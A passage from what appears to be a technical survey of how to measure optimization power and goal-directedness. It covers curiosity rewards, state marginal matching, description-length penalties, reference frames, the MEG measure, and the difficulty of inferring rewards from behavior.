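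In July 2026, Furutanpey and Dustdar tested a single reward, PRIME, meant to work in both of these worlds. PRIME rewards the agent for gaining information about how the environment behaves and subtracts a penalty for randomness that learning cannot remove. It includes no preferred outcomes. The table gives their averages over 15 runs. "Disagreement" is another novelty-seeking method, and the maze column gives the best success rate over any 20 consecutive episodes.

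| Method | Butterflies caught per episode | Peak rate of reaching the exit |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 2.29 | 0.00 |
| SMiRL | 2.71 | 0.01 |
| Disagreement | 1.72 | 1.00 |
| RND | 3.26 | 1.00 |
| PRIME | 3.47 | 0.79 |
| Trained on the task | 4.11 | 0.93 |

PRIME performs respectably in both toy grid worlds, but so does RND, an older method, as Furutanpey and Dustdar acknowledge. Results from two such simple worlds can't show which method is better in general.

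By the end of training, PRIME's success rate in the maze had fallen from its peak of 0.79 to 0.04, while the agent trained on the task kept reaching the exit in 14 of 15 runs. Furutanpey and Dustdar's theory predicts this decline, since a maze that the agent has fully learned offers no more information. PRIME had been reaching the exit because it was unfamiliar, and had no reason to go back once it was familiar. Relying on curiosity to keep an animal out of the dark room has the same problem.

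Even the butterfly result depended on how the designers defined the state. PRIME measures novelty by counting visits to states, and its states include the number of butterflies left. Each catch therefore makes a new set of states available, which Furutanpey and Dustdar identify as the main source of novelty in that world. An agent that counted only visits to its own positions would not have had this incentive to catch butterflies.

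### Matching a chosen distribution

State marginal matching takes the other route and asks for the goal distribution at the outset. Lee, Eysenbach and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Exploration via State Marginal Matching*, proposed it as a way to train robots to explore before anyone knows exactly what task they will face. A policy's *state marginal* is the share of an episode that it spends in each state. Training minimizes the divergence from this distribution to the chosen one, D(p_a‖q), which is the same as maximizing the average of

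log₂ q(x) − log₂ p_a(x)

Suppose the goal distribution q gives position 8 of a dial a probability of 1/2 and position 7 a probability of 1/4, but the agent spends 90% of its time at 8 and 5% at 7. The reward is then −0.85 bits for another visit to 8 and +2.32 bits for a visit to 7, which pushes the agent toward the proportions in q.

Because the reward depends on the agent's own behavior, training can oscillate. In a test grid, the policy sent the agent to the left half, the estimate of p_a adjusted, and the policy then sent the agent to the right. Lee and colleagues prevented this by fitting the estimate to the average of all earlier policies. After training, the explorer picks one of those policies at random for each episode, so the policies match the target collectively.

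They tested the method on a simulated robot arm with a block on a table and on D'Claw, a real three-fingered robot hand that turns a handle. For the arm, the goal distribution was roughly uniform, but it gave low probability to states in which the block had fallen off the table, and it favored small movements and keeping the arm near the block. For the hand, it was uniform over all angles of the handle. The comparison methods for the arm included count-based exploration, ICM, an imitation learner and soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm. All the methods received the same task information, which was treated in state marginal matching as log-probabilities of the goal distribution.

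Under state marginal matching, the arm covered at least as wide a range of states as under the other methods. Lee and colleagues concede that this comparison is somewhat unfair, since their method maximizes coverage. A better test hid goals and measured how quickly each method found them. State marginal matching had a success rate 20% above the next best method and needed only a quarter as many episodes to match ICM's performance. It also turned the handle further in both directions with the real hand than soft actor-critic did (p = 0.019 and p = 0.001 over five training runs). Without averaging over past policies, it lost most of its advantage over ICM in finding goals, so much of the gain came from the training procedure.

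When the goal distribution is uniform, as it was for the card shuffler, matching it means raising entropy as far as possible. Success for Lee and colleagues' robots was therefore nearly the opposite of success for the SMiRL humanoid. Both methods produced useful behavior. The humanoid kept its balance by repeating itself, and one of Lee and colleagues' robots learned to handle an object by trying as wide a range of actions as it could.

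Later work has often taken the target from an expert's behavior instead of specifying it by hand. *Learning To Sample From Diffusion Models Via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies this approach to diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise in steps. It matches the expert's states at intermediate noise levels as well as at the end. But a survey, *Learning from Observation* (2025), warns that matching the states an expert visits does not guarantee reproducing the expert's behavior. For example, a night guard who walks a circuit clockwise and one who walks it counterclockwise spend the same share of time in every corridor, so a divergence between their state distributions would be zero. Some methods therefore match transitions from one state to the next, which would distinguish the two guards.

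## Does choosing the target assume the goal the measure was meant to reveal?

Lee and colleagues could check whether their robots matched the goal distribution because they had written it down before training. An observer who finds an unfamiliar machine has no such distribution to check against. If the observer watches the machine and treats whatever it usually brings about as its goal, every machine gets a perfect score.

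Suppose a ball rolls down a hill with three holes. Over many trials it stops in the large hole ten times out of 16, in the medium one five times and in the small one once. If the observer sets the goal distribution q to (10/16, 5/16, 1/16), q equals the achieved distribution p_a, so D(p_a‖q) is zero, the lowest possible value. The observer can fit the goal to the results under the other measures too, by drawing the goal set G around the places where the ball stops or by ranking whatever happened above everything else. The observer can also give utility 1 to every result the system produces and 0 to the rest, so that no other system could have a higher expected utility.

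The ball example comes from the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, where MacDermott suggested that something like a utility function might describe how often the ball ends up in each hole. He then noted that if we take a utility function from a system's typical behavior, "trying to measure its optimisation power against it gets a bit circular."

On the dial, if the goal set contains only the final position, any outcome that is certain scores 3 bits. Controller A then counts as a perfect optimizer for 8, and controller B as a perfect optimizer for 1. Goal sets and rankings were supposed to distinguish these two controllers, but they cannot if the observer takes the target from the result.

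*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) gives examples that are harder to take seriously. A broken thermostat that always outputs 20° can be described as having the goal of setting the room to 20°. A rock can be described as trying to roll downhill, or as trying to convince all observers that it is a rock. The paper also cites a classical result that a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behavior, since no alternative would have earned more.

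### Achievement and attribution

The circularity affects the question of how strongly a system achieves a given goal (*achievement*) differently from the question of whether the system has a goal and what it is (*attribution*).

It is legitimate to supply a target when measuring achievement. The parcel sender wants parcels on time and can score couriers by that standard without knowing their motives. Someone buying a water bath can likewise test it against 36.5°C. Different targets give the same system different scores, but the scores don't contradict each other. If an owner wants the dial at 1, controller B achieves 3 bits of optimization toward that owner's target.

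The same calculation can't be used to attribute a goal to a system. The 3 bits for controller B were computed on the assumption that 1 was the target, so they can't be evidence that it was. Trying many targets and keeping the one with the highest score doesn't help. For any outcome x, the goal set that contains x and has the lowest default probability is {x} itself, so the search always picks the set containing only the outcome that occurred, whatever the system is.

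A critic in the same thread made a related complaint about Yudkowsky's ranking score, comparing it to defining an atom by how well the hypothesis "an atom is happening" predicts the world. Altair replied that the score only measures how much optimization is happening, while his own definition rests on movement up an ordering. Similarly, length measures how much of an object there is, but an object isn't defined as "a thing that has length."

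This is a fair reply to the complaint about definitions, but it doesn't remove the need for a target. Any change moves the state up *some* ordering, so Altair's definition, like Yudkowsky's measure, needs a specified ordering.

Another commenter answered that length seems to belong to the object, whereas Yudkowsky's score is "map-shaped" because it depends on somebody's probabilities. The commenter also called the score "behaviorist" because it ignores how the system reached the outcome. For example, if one button produces the best possible world and the button beside it produces a taco, pressing either is equally easy, but the scores are vastly different.

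That difference is correct for achievement, since one button does bring about a much better result, but misleading for attribution, because whoever built the button did nearly all the work. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues more generally that if outward behavior is the only evidence for agency, it becomes the de facto marker of agency, although it can easily mislead about what is happening inside. The paper recommends studying the underlying mechanisms. This would help a lot with the buttons, but with a less familiar mechanism, the observer would still need some way to tell which part of it represents a goal.

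### Charging for the goal's description

A different remedy is to let observers choose any target but count the length of its description against the claim that the system is optimizing for it. Yudkowsky proposed a version of this in *Measuring Optimization Power*. If 30 coin flips give a random-looking string, he asked, how do we know that a mind didn't want exactly that string? His answer was that describing what the mind wants and how powerful it is should shorten the total description of what we observe. If it doesn't, calling the system an optimizer has no predictive benefit.

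To see how this works, take a panel of 20 switches, each equally likely to be at 0 or 1 by default. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible states. Let K(G) be the length in bits of the shortest description of the goal set in some fixed language. The score after the charge is

−log₂ p(G) − K(G)

Suppose the language takes 4 bits to express "all zeros" or "ten zeros first", and about one bit per switch to express anything without a pattern.

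| Final state | Proposed target | Bits earned | Cost of description | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random-looking string | That exact string | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| All zeros | All zeros | 20 | 4 | 16 |
| Ten zeros, then ten random digits | That exact string | 20 | 14 | 6 |
| Ten zeros, then ten random digits | Any string with ten zeros first | 10 | 4 | 6 |

The random-looking string now scores zero, because the penalty for the length of its description cancels the score for hitting it. The string of all zeros has a short description, so it keeps most of its score.

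This charge has a close relative in algorithmic information theory, the field that algorithmic entropy comes from. For strings of n digits that are all equally likely, *Algorithmic information theory and martingales* (2009) defines the *randomness deficiency* as n minus the string's complexity, C(x), which is the length of its shortest program. That is the net score when the proposed target is the exact final state. *On Algorithmic Statistics for space-bounded algorithms* (2017) gives the version for any distribution P,

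d(x|P) = −log₂ P(x) − C(x|P)

where C(x|P) is the length of the shortest program that produces x when P is already available.

A large deficiency is rare under the default. *Rate Distortion and Denoising of Individual Data Using Kolmogorov complexity*, which describes deficiency as our "disbelief" that x came from random sampling, proves this by counting programs. Fewer than 2¹⁰ programs are shorter than 10 bits, so fewer than 1,024 of the 1,048,576 switch settings can have a deficiency above 10 bits. The default therefore produces such a setting with probability below 1 in 1,024. High uncharged scores are not rare in this way, because every setting scores 20 bits if the observer may choose the target afterward.

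The guarantee also covers larger goal sets. If no description is the beginning of another, the sum of 2^(−K(G)) over all goal sets is at most 1. A goal set has a net score of at least m only if its default probability is at most 2^(−K(G)−m). The default probabilities of all such goal sets therefore sum to at most 2^(−m), so the chance that the default hits any of them is also at most 2^(−m), however many targets the observer tries.

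*An Algorithmic Information Theory Critique of Statistical Arguments for Intelligent Design* (Devine, 2009) applied randomness deficiency to a dispute about biology. William Dembski had argued that we can infer design from an event if it is very improbable and also fits a pattern specified independently of it. In his archery analogy, we learn nothing about the archer from a bull's-eye painted around an arrow after it lands. Devine agreed that the pattern matters but found Dembski's test for it unworkable, and proposed measuring how far a description of the outcome can be compressed.

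His example is 200 coin tosses. Describing 200 heads in a row takes a little more than 8 bits, about 192 fewer than recording each toss. Describing a mix of 180 heads and 20 tails takes about 94 bits, a saving of about 106. Dembski's measure assigns 200 bits to each sequence, as would a goal set containing only that sequence.

### The goal drops out

The penalty stops observers from inventing goals for random results, but it doesn't identify which goal a system has. The last two rows of the table tie at 6 bits. The target in one row is the exact string, and in the other it is any string that starts with ten zeros. A single result gives no reason to prefer either target.

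The tie follows from a general limit. Any goal set G that contains x provides a way to describe x: describe G, then give x's position in a list of G's members, which takes log₂|G| bits. Apart from a small overhead, C(x) is therefore no more than K(G) + log₂|G|. With a uniform default over strings of n digits, this means

n − log₂|G| − K(G) ≤ n − C(x)

The left side is the net score for G, and the right side is the randomness deficiency of x. So no goal set can score higher than the exact final state by more than the overhead. *On Algorithmic Statistics* calls the amount by which a set falls short, K(G) + log₂|G| − C(x), its *optimality deficiency*.

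If the observer picks the target that scores best after a penalty for the length of its description, the score depends only on how compressible the final state is. Like algorithmic entropy, it can't distinguish a wanted state from an equally simple unwanted one. Altair is comfortable with a measure like this and suggests that a system is "objectively optimized" if the complexity of its state falls, though he said he was still working through the math.

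Subtracting the bits needed to describe a goal can also give a low score to a real goal that has a long description. Suppose a locksmith sets a lock with 20 binary switches to a combination that the owner picked at random. He has done what the owner asked, but the net score is about zero. If he sets 100 locks to that combination, the result scores 2,000 bits. Describing the combination and the number of locks takes perhaps 30 bits, so the net score is about 1,970. Repetition can raise the net score for a complicated goal because the observer has to describe the goal only once.

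In practice, Yudkowsky expects an observer to use some of the evidence to infer what a mind wants and some to infer how powerful it is. The remaining evidence must then match what those inferences predict, and the gain in accuracy must be large enough to justify assuming a mind.

But we also have to compare the goal with other explanations. A factory defect could leave 100 locks on one combination just as reliably as a locksmith could. Yudkowsky notes that if a coin always comes up heads, we can say "the coin always comes up heads" without adding that it wants to. In his view, talk of goals is useful when we can predict where a system will end up even if we disturb it and can't predict its intermediate steps. He accepts that this depends on the observer as well as the system, and adds that a sufficiently powerful mind might predict humans by modeling their brains as machinery, without mentioning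 their goals.

### The choice of language

Description length is defined only relative to a language. If the language has a one-bit word for the random-looking switch setting, that setting has a net score of 19 bits, which is higher than the score for all zeros in the table. An observer could therefore inflate the score by choosing the language after seeing the result.

The usual defense is that any general-purpose programming language can simulate any other, so switching languages changes a description's length by at most the size of a translation program, which doesn't grow with the object being described. Devine adds that the effect mostly cancels when comparing different outputs of the same machine, and that it is small for a simple machine. This is reassuring for the atoms in a house but much less so for 20 switches, since a translation program could easily take more than 20 bits.

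Hibbard (2008) found a related problem in Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's formal measure of intelligence, which averages an agent's performance over many environments and gives simpler ones more weight. He showed that the measure is biased unless one restricts which universal machine defines simplicity.

The language is in fact doing the job of a goal distribution. As in Wentworth's construction, a code that spends L(x) bits on state x corresponds to the distribution q(x) = 2^(−L(x)). If the target is the exact final state, the net score is

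−log₂ p(x) − L(x) = log₂ [q(x)/p(x)]

Averaged over the results a system produces, this equals D(p_a‖p) − D(p_a‖q). It is high when the results are far from the default and close to what the language makes easy to describe. A building crew would score high in a language with short words for walls and roofs, and a demolition crew would score high in one with short words for rubble. Fixing a general-purpose language before looking at the system protects against circularity, because such a language wasn't made for any particular goal.

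The deficiency is also hard to calculate in practice, because no procedure can find the shortest program for every string. Devine points out that any description we do find still sets an upper limit on the complexity, and therefore a lower limit on the deficiency. An observer can thus show that a switch setting has a pattern but can't show in general that it has none. A setting that looks random might be 20 consecutive binary digits of π, starting at a position that is easy to specify.

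### Order that physics produces unaided

A high net score is evidence against the default, which isn't the same as evidence for a goal. Devine's example is lodestone, a naturally magnetic mineral. The magnetic spins of its iron atoms point in random directions above a certain temperature, but can all line up below it. Ordinary physics produces this alignment without anyone's help, even though for a modest lump it is like tossing about 10²³ heads in a row, which would never happen by chance in the lifetime of the universe.

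Devine used the example of lodestone to criticize Dembski's test for ruling out natural laws before chance. He argued that one should reject chance first, and then ask whether natural processes could have produced the result. The same caution applies to measures of optimization. Altair observes that an ice cube has lower complexity than the same amount of liquid water, so by his criterion a pond that freezes overnight has been optimized. This may not be a problem for him, since he thinks of optimization as something a whole system does, with no agent required. But the criterion is not much use for finding agents, because natural processes such as freezing also meet it.

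One response is to include physics in the default. Suppose each of the 20 switches has a spring that leaves it at 0 with probability 15/16. All zeros then happens by default more than a quarter of the time, so it scores only about 1.9 bits, less than the 4 bits needed to describe it. The theory allows non-uniform defaults like this one. *Algorithmic tests and randomness with respect to a class of measures* (2011) defines a universal randomness test for every computable default distribution, and the logarithm of that test gives the deficiency in bits.

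This correction works as long as the observer knows how much physics to include in the default. The builders are physical too, so a default that included their brains and muscles would make the house a likely outcome, and most of their score would disappear. The default has to include the springs but leave out the builders, so the observer must already have decided which parts of the world could be the optimizer.

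### Hidden inputs to entropy reduction

The circularity can also affect entropy reduction. This measure has no target, but it requires a choice of variables, and a target can enter through that choice. Suppose a controller leaves the eight-position dial at 2, 4, 6 or 8 with equal probability. The controller removes all the entropy if an observer records only whether the position is odd or even, but none if the observer records only whether it is in the upper or lower half. An observer could also record whether the dial is at one of the positions where this controller leaves it. That variable is uncertain by default and certain afterward, but only because it was defined to fit what the controller does.

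How finely to divide the states is a similar choice. *Preliminary Thoughts on Quantifying Optimisation* groups configurations into *macrostates* and considers only how well the members of a macrostate do on the objective function. It counts less probable macrostates as better. If positions 7 and 8 on the dial form one macrostate and the other six form another, reaching the smaller one scores −log₂(1/4), or 2 bits, the same as the goal set {7, 8} gives. The score still depends on a goal, even though the calculation doesn't mention one, because someone used a goal to choose the groups.

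The observer must also choose which subsystem to measure. Suppose one dial is known to be at 8 and another is at a random position, and a machine swaps their positions. The first dial gains 3 bits of entropy, the second loses 3, and the total for the pair stays the same. Whether the machine counts as reducing entropy therefore depends on which dials the observer includes.

The boundary around the optimizer matters as much. Abel and colleagues mention Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which we might count as part of the person or part of the surroundings. Similarly, the boundary around a thermostat could include the furnace or leave it out. The default is a hot room if removing the thermostat leaves the furnace running all day, and a cold room if it removes the furnace too.

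That makes the default distribution the most troublesome input, and both entropy reduction and the preference-based measures depend on it. The commenter who described the two buttons considered a non-uniform default, so that getting a taco in a desert would count for more than getting one in Berkeley. But we would need some way to know that tacos are less likely in the desert. The commenter wrote that figuring out the default "is the entire problem, basically", since a correct default would already contain most of what we wanted to know about which tasks are hard.

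Another commenter in the thread gave an example of a careless default going badly wrong. The example is a list of outcomes with "the laws of physics continue unbroken" at the top, followed by a billion ways of breaking them. If every outcome counts equally, a system that does nothing scores about 30 bits. The commenter concluded that some default is unavoidable, and that people who claim their measures do without one still use one while "pretending it is 'objective'".

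A controlled experiment can supply the default for the room-tidying robot, but the experimenter still has to decide what should happen in the robot's absence. The robot scored 11 bits on the assumption that the room would almost certainly stay untidy without it. If the owner would notice the mess and tidy it by hand half the time, the score falls to 1 bit. An owner deciding whether to keep the robot needs the second comparison, while an engineer studying what the robot can do probably needs the first. With an unfamiliar machine, it may not be obvious which version of the experiment to run.

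Abel and colleagues argue that such choices can't be eliminated. In their account, any measurement of agency requires a *reference frame*, which specifies:

- the boundary of the system;
- the causal variables used to decide whether it is the source of its actions;
- a principle for telling meaningful goals from trivial ones;
- which changes in its behavior count as adaptation.

"Agency Is Frame-Dependent" cites a causal method for discovering agents, which can find an agent under one choice of variables and none under another. The paper describes its argument as purely philosophical, and leaves a precise definition of a reference frame and a formal proof to later work.

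Abel and colleagues also call the choices arbitrary, which seems too strong. A train's speed depends on a reference frame too, but passengers and people on the platform can state their frames and convert between them. Abel and colleagues suggest that one might choose frames by how well they predict or explain a system's behavior. For achievement, the choice is often easier because the person asking has a purpose that settles most of the frame. The robot's owner knows which room matters, what counts as tidy and what would happen if the robot were gone. For attribution, there is no such owner, so a frame has to be justified by how well it predicts the system's behavior. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) does this by scoring a proposed goal on how well it predicts a system's decisions.

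## Can the goal be inferred from behavior instead of being supplied?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we are justified in ascribing a goal to a system when doing so helps us predict its behavior. *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, by MacDermott and three coauthors, turns this idea into a measure called *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG). An observer still has to propose a goal, but MEG scores it by how well it predicts the system's decisions, and a goal that predicts them no better than random guessing scores zero.

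### Scoring a goal by its predictions

In the paper's main example, a mouse stands in the middle of a short corridor. It sees cheese to its left or its right, with equal probability, and runs one way or the other. Suppose it runs toward the cheese 80% of the time. The calculation has three steps:

1. Propose a utility function, such as +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
2. For every level of expected utility the mouse could achieve, find the policy that achieves it with the most entropy in its decisions. This is the least committed policy, because it assumes nothing about the mouse except how well it does.
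3. Choose whichever of these policies best predicts the mouse's actual decisions, and compare its predictions with a uniform guess.

For a system with policy π, the score is

MEG_u(π) = max_π′ E_π [ Σ ( log₂ π′(d|s) − log₂ (1/n) ) ]

Here π′ ranges over the policies from step 2, d is a decision, s is what the system observes beforehand, and n is the number of available actions. The sum runs over all the system's decisions. When there is only one, the policies from step 2 have the form

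π′(d|s) = 2^(βE[u|d,s]) / Σ_d′ 2^(βE[u|d′,s])

β is the *rationality parameter*. At β = 0 the choice is random, and the better action becomes more likely as β grows.

With β = 1, the formula predicts that the mouse will run toward the cheese with probability 2/(2 + ½), or 80%. The average log-probability of its decisions is 0.8 log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 = −0.72 bits, compared with −1 bit for a uniform guess, so the mouse scores 0.28 bits. With β = 2, the predicted probability would be too high, at 94%, and the score would be only 0.11 bits. A mouse that always runs toward the cheese scores 1 bit, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

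Fitting β also removes cross-entropy's scaling problem, because doubling every utility halves the best β. The older method that MEG adapts doesn't make this adjustment. If an observer puts a known utility function into that method's formula, doubling the utilities raises the predicted chance of running toward the cheese from about 88% to 98%. A perfectly reliable mouse then looks more goal-directed, even though its behavior hasn't changed.

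### Seekers and avoiders

A mouse that runs *away* from the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.28 bits, because β = −1 predicts its behavior just as well. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* proves more generally that multiplying a utility function by any nonzero number, even a negative one, leaves every score unchanged, and that the uniquely worst policy scores as high as the uniquely best. The paper acknowledges this in a footnote and explains that the score measures how unlikely a policy's performance is to be an accident.

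The eight-position dial gives the same result. If a controller can choose any position and the utility of a position is its number, controllers A and B both score 3 bits, and C scores 1.62 bits. The reversed version of Garrabrant's measure gave the same values, except that B's was negative. They match because, for a single decision like this one, MEG is also the smallest divergence from random choice that would produce the same expected utility.

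MEG therefore shows that B's behavior is strongly related to the owner's ranking, but not whether B is moving up or down it. The simple correction suggested in the footnote is to make the score negative whenever a policy does worse than random choice, which gives B a score of −3 bits.

*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) defines another score, the *intention quotient*, which distinguishes pursuing a supplied goal from avoiding it. The quotient places a policy's chance of reaching the goal on a scale from 0, for the available policy that best avoids the goal, to 1, for the one that best achieves it. If those two policies reach the goal 30% and 70% of the time, a policy that reaches it 62% of the time scores (0.62 − 0.30)/(0.70 − 0.30) = 0.8. When the gap between the two is small, the quotient is poor evidence of intention, because the system's actions hardly affect whether the goal is reached.

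### When the utility function is unknown

A low MEG score for one utility function doesn't show that a system has no goal. If utility equals the dial's position, a controller that always leaves the dial at 5 barely beats the random average of 4.5 and scores about 0.03 bits. The same controller scores 3 bits for a utility function that assigns value only to position 5.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* therefore defines two further versions of its measure. One takes the highest score over a class of utility functions, and the other takes it over all utility functions of some chosen variables. The second could help when someone suspects that a content recommender influences its users' preferences but doesn't know in which direction.

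The score depends heavily on the choice of target variables. A mouse that always runs left gets the cheese half the time, so it scores zero for every utility function of "cheese or no cheese". If the target variable is instead the direction it runs, it scores the full bit. Any system whose behavior is certain gets the maximum score when its own actions are the target, so the paper leaves actions out of the target variables. That isn't possible on the dial, where choosing an action is the same as choosing an outcome.

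### Tests beside a cliff

The paper's experiments used CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. An agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right without stepping onto a cliff along the top row. With probability 0.3, wind pushes it one extra square upward. The goal gives a reward of +10, the cliff −10 and every other square −1. For the unknown-utility version, a small neural network represented candidate utility functions that assigned values to squares.

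MacDermott and his coauthors first tested policies that took the best action except on a set fraction of moves, which were random. As that fraction rose from 10% to 50%, the score for the true reward fell from 2.4 to 0.20, and the unknown-utility score fell from 26.1 to 2.9. These scores use natural logarithms, so each unit is about 1.44 bits. Both scores were close to zero once 70% of the moves were random.

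They then tested optimal policies for goal regions of different lengths:

| Squares in the goal region | Score for the true reward | Score with unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the true reward mostly falls as the goal gets easier, because more policies do well and success is weaker evidence of optimization. The unknown-utility score stays high because the optimal policy heads for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts the policy's behavior better than the true reward does. So the best-scoring goal is narrower than the one the policy is optimal for.

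With one goal square, the unknown-utility score is lower than the true-reward score, even though a complete search over a class containing the true reward could not give a lower score. The paper warns that its search finds only a lower bound. The score of 2.4 for a policy with just 10% random moves is surprisingly low, probably because the true-reward score depends only on expected reward, even over a sequence of decisions, and random moves beside a cliff reduce that reward sharply.

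### Goals against mechanisms

MEG compares a goal with random guessing, but a mechanical rule might predict the behavior better than either. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare these explanations directly. They describe a *device* by a rule from inputs to outputs, and an *agent* by the utility function it pursues. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behavior) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

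where M_g is the probability of the observed actions averaged over the candidate agents, and M_d is the same average over the candidate devices.

They tested this on a triangle moving around a grid with four colored balloons. A device's next move depends on its last move and the type of cell in front of it. These inputs have 24 combinations, which allow roughly 10¹⁴ deterministic rules, and the average also covers noisy versions. An agent heads for one of the balloons with some unknown error rate. The table gives the negative natural logarithm of each average, so a lower number means a better explanation.

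| Behavior | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Turns whenever it faces a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Heads for one balloon, then another | 64.49 | 30.30 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

The direct route to the magenta balloon favors an agent by odds of about 940 to 1. The clumsy route to the blue balloon also favors an agent, since that balloon is hard to reach by accident. For the path that changes direction, Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to switch goals. Without that allowance, the agent figure would have been 92.14, and the device explanation would have been favored.

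The random walk gets a 92% probability of being a device, although a uniform guess, at 138.63, would have predicted it slightly better than either average. The calculation has no third category for behavior that neither explanation predicts well. The wall-follower's result also depends on the candidate goals, all four of which involved balloons. Orseau and colleagues say that the simple turning rule removes the temptation to describe this system as wanting to avoid walls.

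Some systems can't be described by a short mechanical rule. The mechanical description of AlphaGo's policy network, which chooses moves in the board game Go, is a long list of apparently arbitrary weights, while the description "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a lot. A thermostat is a borderline case because its mechanical and goal-based descriptions are about equally simple.

This approach can also fail to distinguish seeking a goal from avoiding it. Orseau and colleagues start by assuming that every error rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely. So in a world with only two actions, one of them best, a mouse that always chose wrongly would get the same probability of being a cheese-seeker as one that always chose correctly.

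### Changing the consequences

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. Under this definition, a rock that happens to fit a pipe exactly and blocks the water is not an agent. An observer who looks only at what the rock does might conclude that its goal is to block the pipe, but the rock would stay as it is if the pipe were wider.

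Their example is another mouse, this time on ice with a square on each side. It reaches the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so choosing right gets the cheese 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70% of the time, and choosing left gets it 30% of the time. If experimenters start putting the cheese mostly on the left, and the mouse learns this, it should start choosing left. It should also change its choice if the ice starts sending it the wrong way most of the time.

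Further experiments can separate what the mouse wants from what it uses to get it. If the mouse stops adapting to changes in the ice once its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, then position mattered only as a means to the cheese. Kenton and colleagues turn these tests into an algorithm that identifies which variables are decisions and which are utilities. They prove the algorithm correct under several assumptions, including that agents respond optimally to every change.

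The thermostat is easier to classify here. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the installed thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat isn't an agent. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with its design process does count as one. The same goes for most programs trained by reinforcement learning, because the training process adapts but the finished policy usually doesn't.

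This test provides better evidence of a goal than watching the system under fixed conditions, but it requires much more control, because experimenters must be able to change how the world works and let the system learn about the change. The algorithm also checks only whether the decisions change. A mouse that avoids cheese would adapt too, so its diagram would look the same as a cheese-seeking mouse's, and an observer would have to see which way each mouse ran to tell them apart.

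*Measuring Goal-Directedness* criticizes the algorithm for requiring someone to label in advance which variables describe mechanisms, such as the slipperiness of the ice. With different labels, the same mouse may not count as an agent. MEG doesn't need these labels, and it gives a degree of goal-directedness instead of a yes or no. But the paper acknowledges that a MEG score may not hold outside the conditions in which it was measured, and suggests that experiments like those of Kenton and colleagues might help.

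### Different goals, the same behavior

Inferring a reward function from behavior is called *inverse reinforcement learning*. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) points out that several reward functions often fit the observations equally well, even with unlimited data.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that, for systems that follow the exponential choice rule with a known β, two reward functions produce the same policy if and only if they differ by a combination of two changes.

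One change, called *potential shaping*, alters when rewards arrive. Suppose a courier gets a reward of 10 for reaching a house on the far side of a bridge. Another scheme could give 4 for reaching the bridge, take back 4 if the courier returns to the depot, and give 6 for going on to the house. Every trip that ends at the house earns a total of 10 under both schemes, so they encourage the same behavior.

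The other change moves reward between the possible results of an action without altering the average reward. Suppose a door leads to one of two rooms with equal probability. A system that values the rooms at 10 and 0 will treat the door the same way as a system that values both at 5. The two systems will behave differently only if someone rebuilds the door so that it always leads to the second room. Observing a system under changed conditions can therefore rule out some goals that fit its ordinary behavior.

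There is a deeper ambiguity that more observation may not remove. Armstrong and Mindermann set it out in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They separate a reward function from a *planner*, the process that turns the reward function into behavior, with all its biases and mistakes. Any reward function is then compatible with any behavior, given a suitable planner. Controller B, which always leaves the dial at 1, could be any of these:

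- a planner that always chooses 1, with no preferences at all;
- a planner that chooses the highest reward, with a preference for 1;
- a planner that chooses the lowest reward, with an aversion to 1.

Favoring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem. Reversing both the planner and the reward function leaves behavior unchanged and adds very little to the description. An agent that perfectly pursues low positions therefore has a description about as long as that of an agent that wants high positions but always chooses the worst action for reaching them. This argument assumes a reasonable description language, which Armstrong and Mindermann don't define precisely, but it is hard to see why either description would be much shorter in any natural choice of language.

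The choice of description doesn't matter for predicting controller B, but it matters a lot if we want to help B achieve its goal. Armstrong and Mindermann show that without assumptions about the planner, someone acting on an inferred reward function can't rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst possible. They conclude that we need *normative assumptions*, which we can't get from observation alone. One such assumption is that β is positive, meaning that a system does better than chance at achieving its goal. This is sensible for most systems, but their behavior doesn't establish it.

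### Which cheese?

Inferring a goal from behavior also requires assuming a list of candidate goals. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) ask whether a mouse that runs toward cheese wants that particular piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Experimenters could swap the cheese or feed the mouse beforehand, but the goal could always include another condition they haven't tested. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, and that a score describes the fit between a system and the observer's model of it.

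Their point about detail is sound, but one of their counterexamples to MEG is weaker. In it, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it runs, so random behavior looks the same as optimal behavior. But if every policy gives the same utility, the only policy in step 2 of the calculation is the uniform one. The mouse therefore scores zero, which is the right answer when its behavior provides no evidence about the goal.

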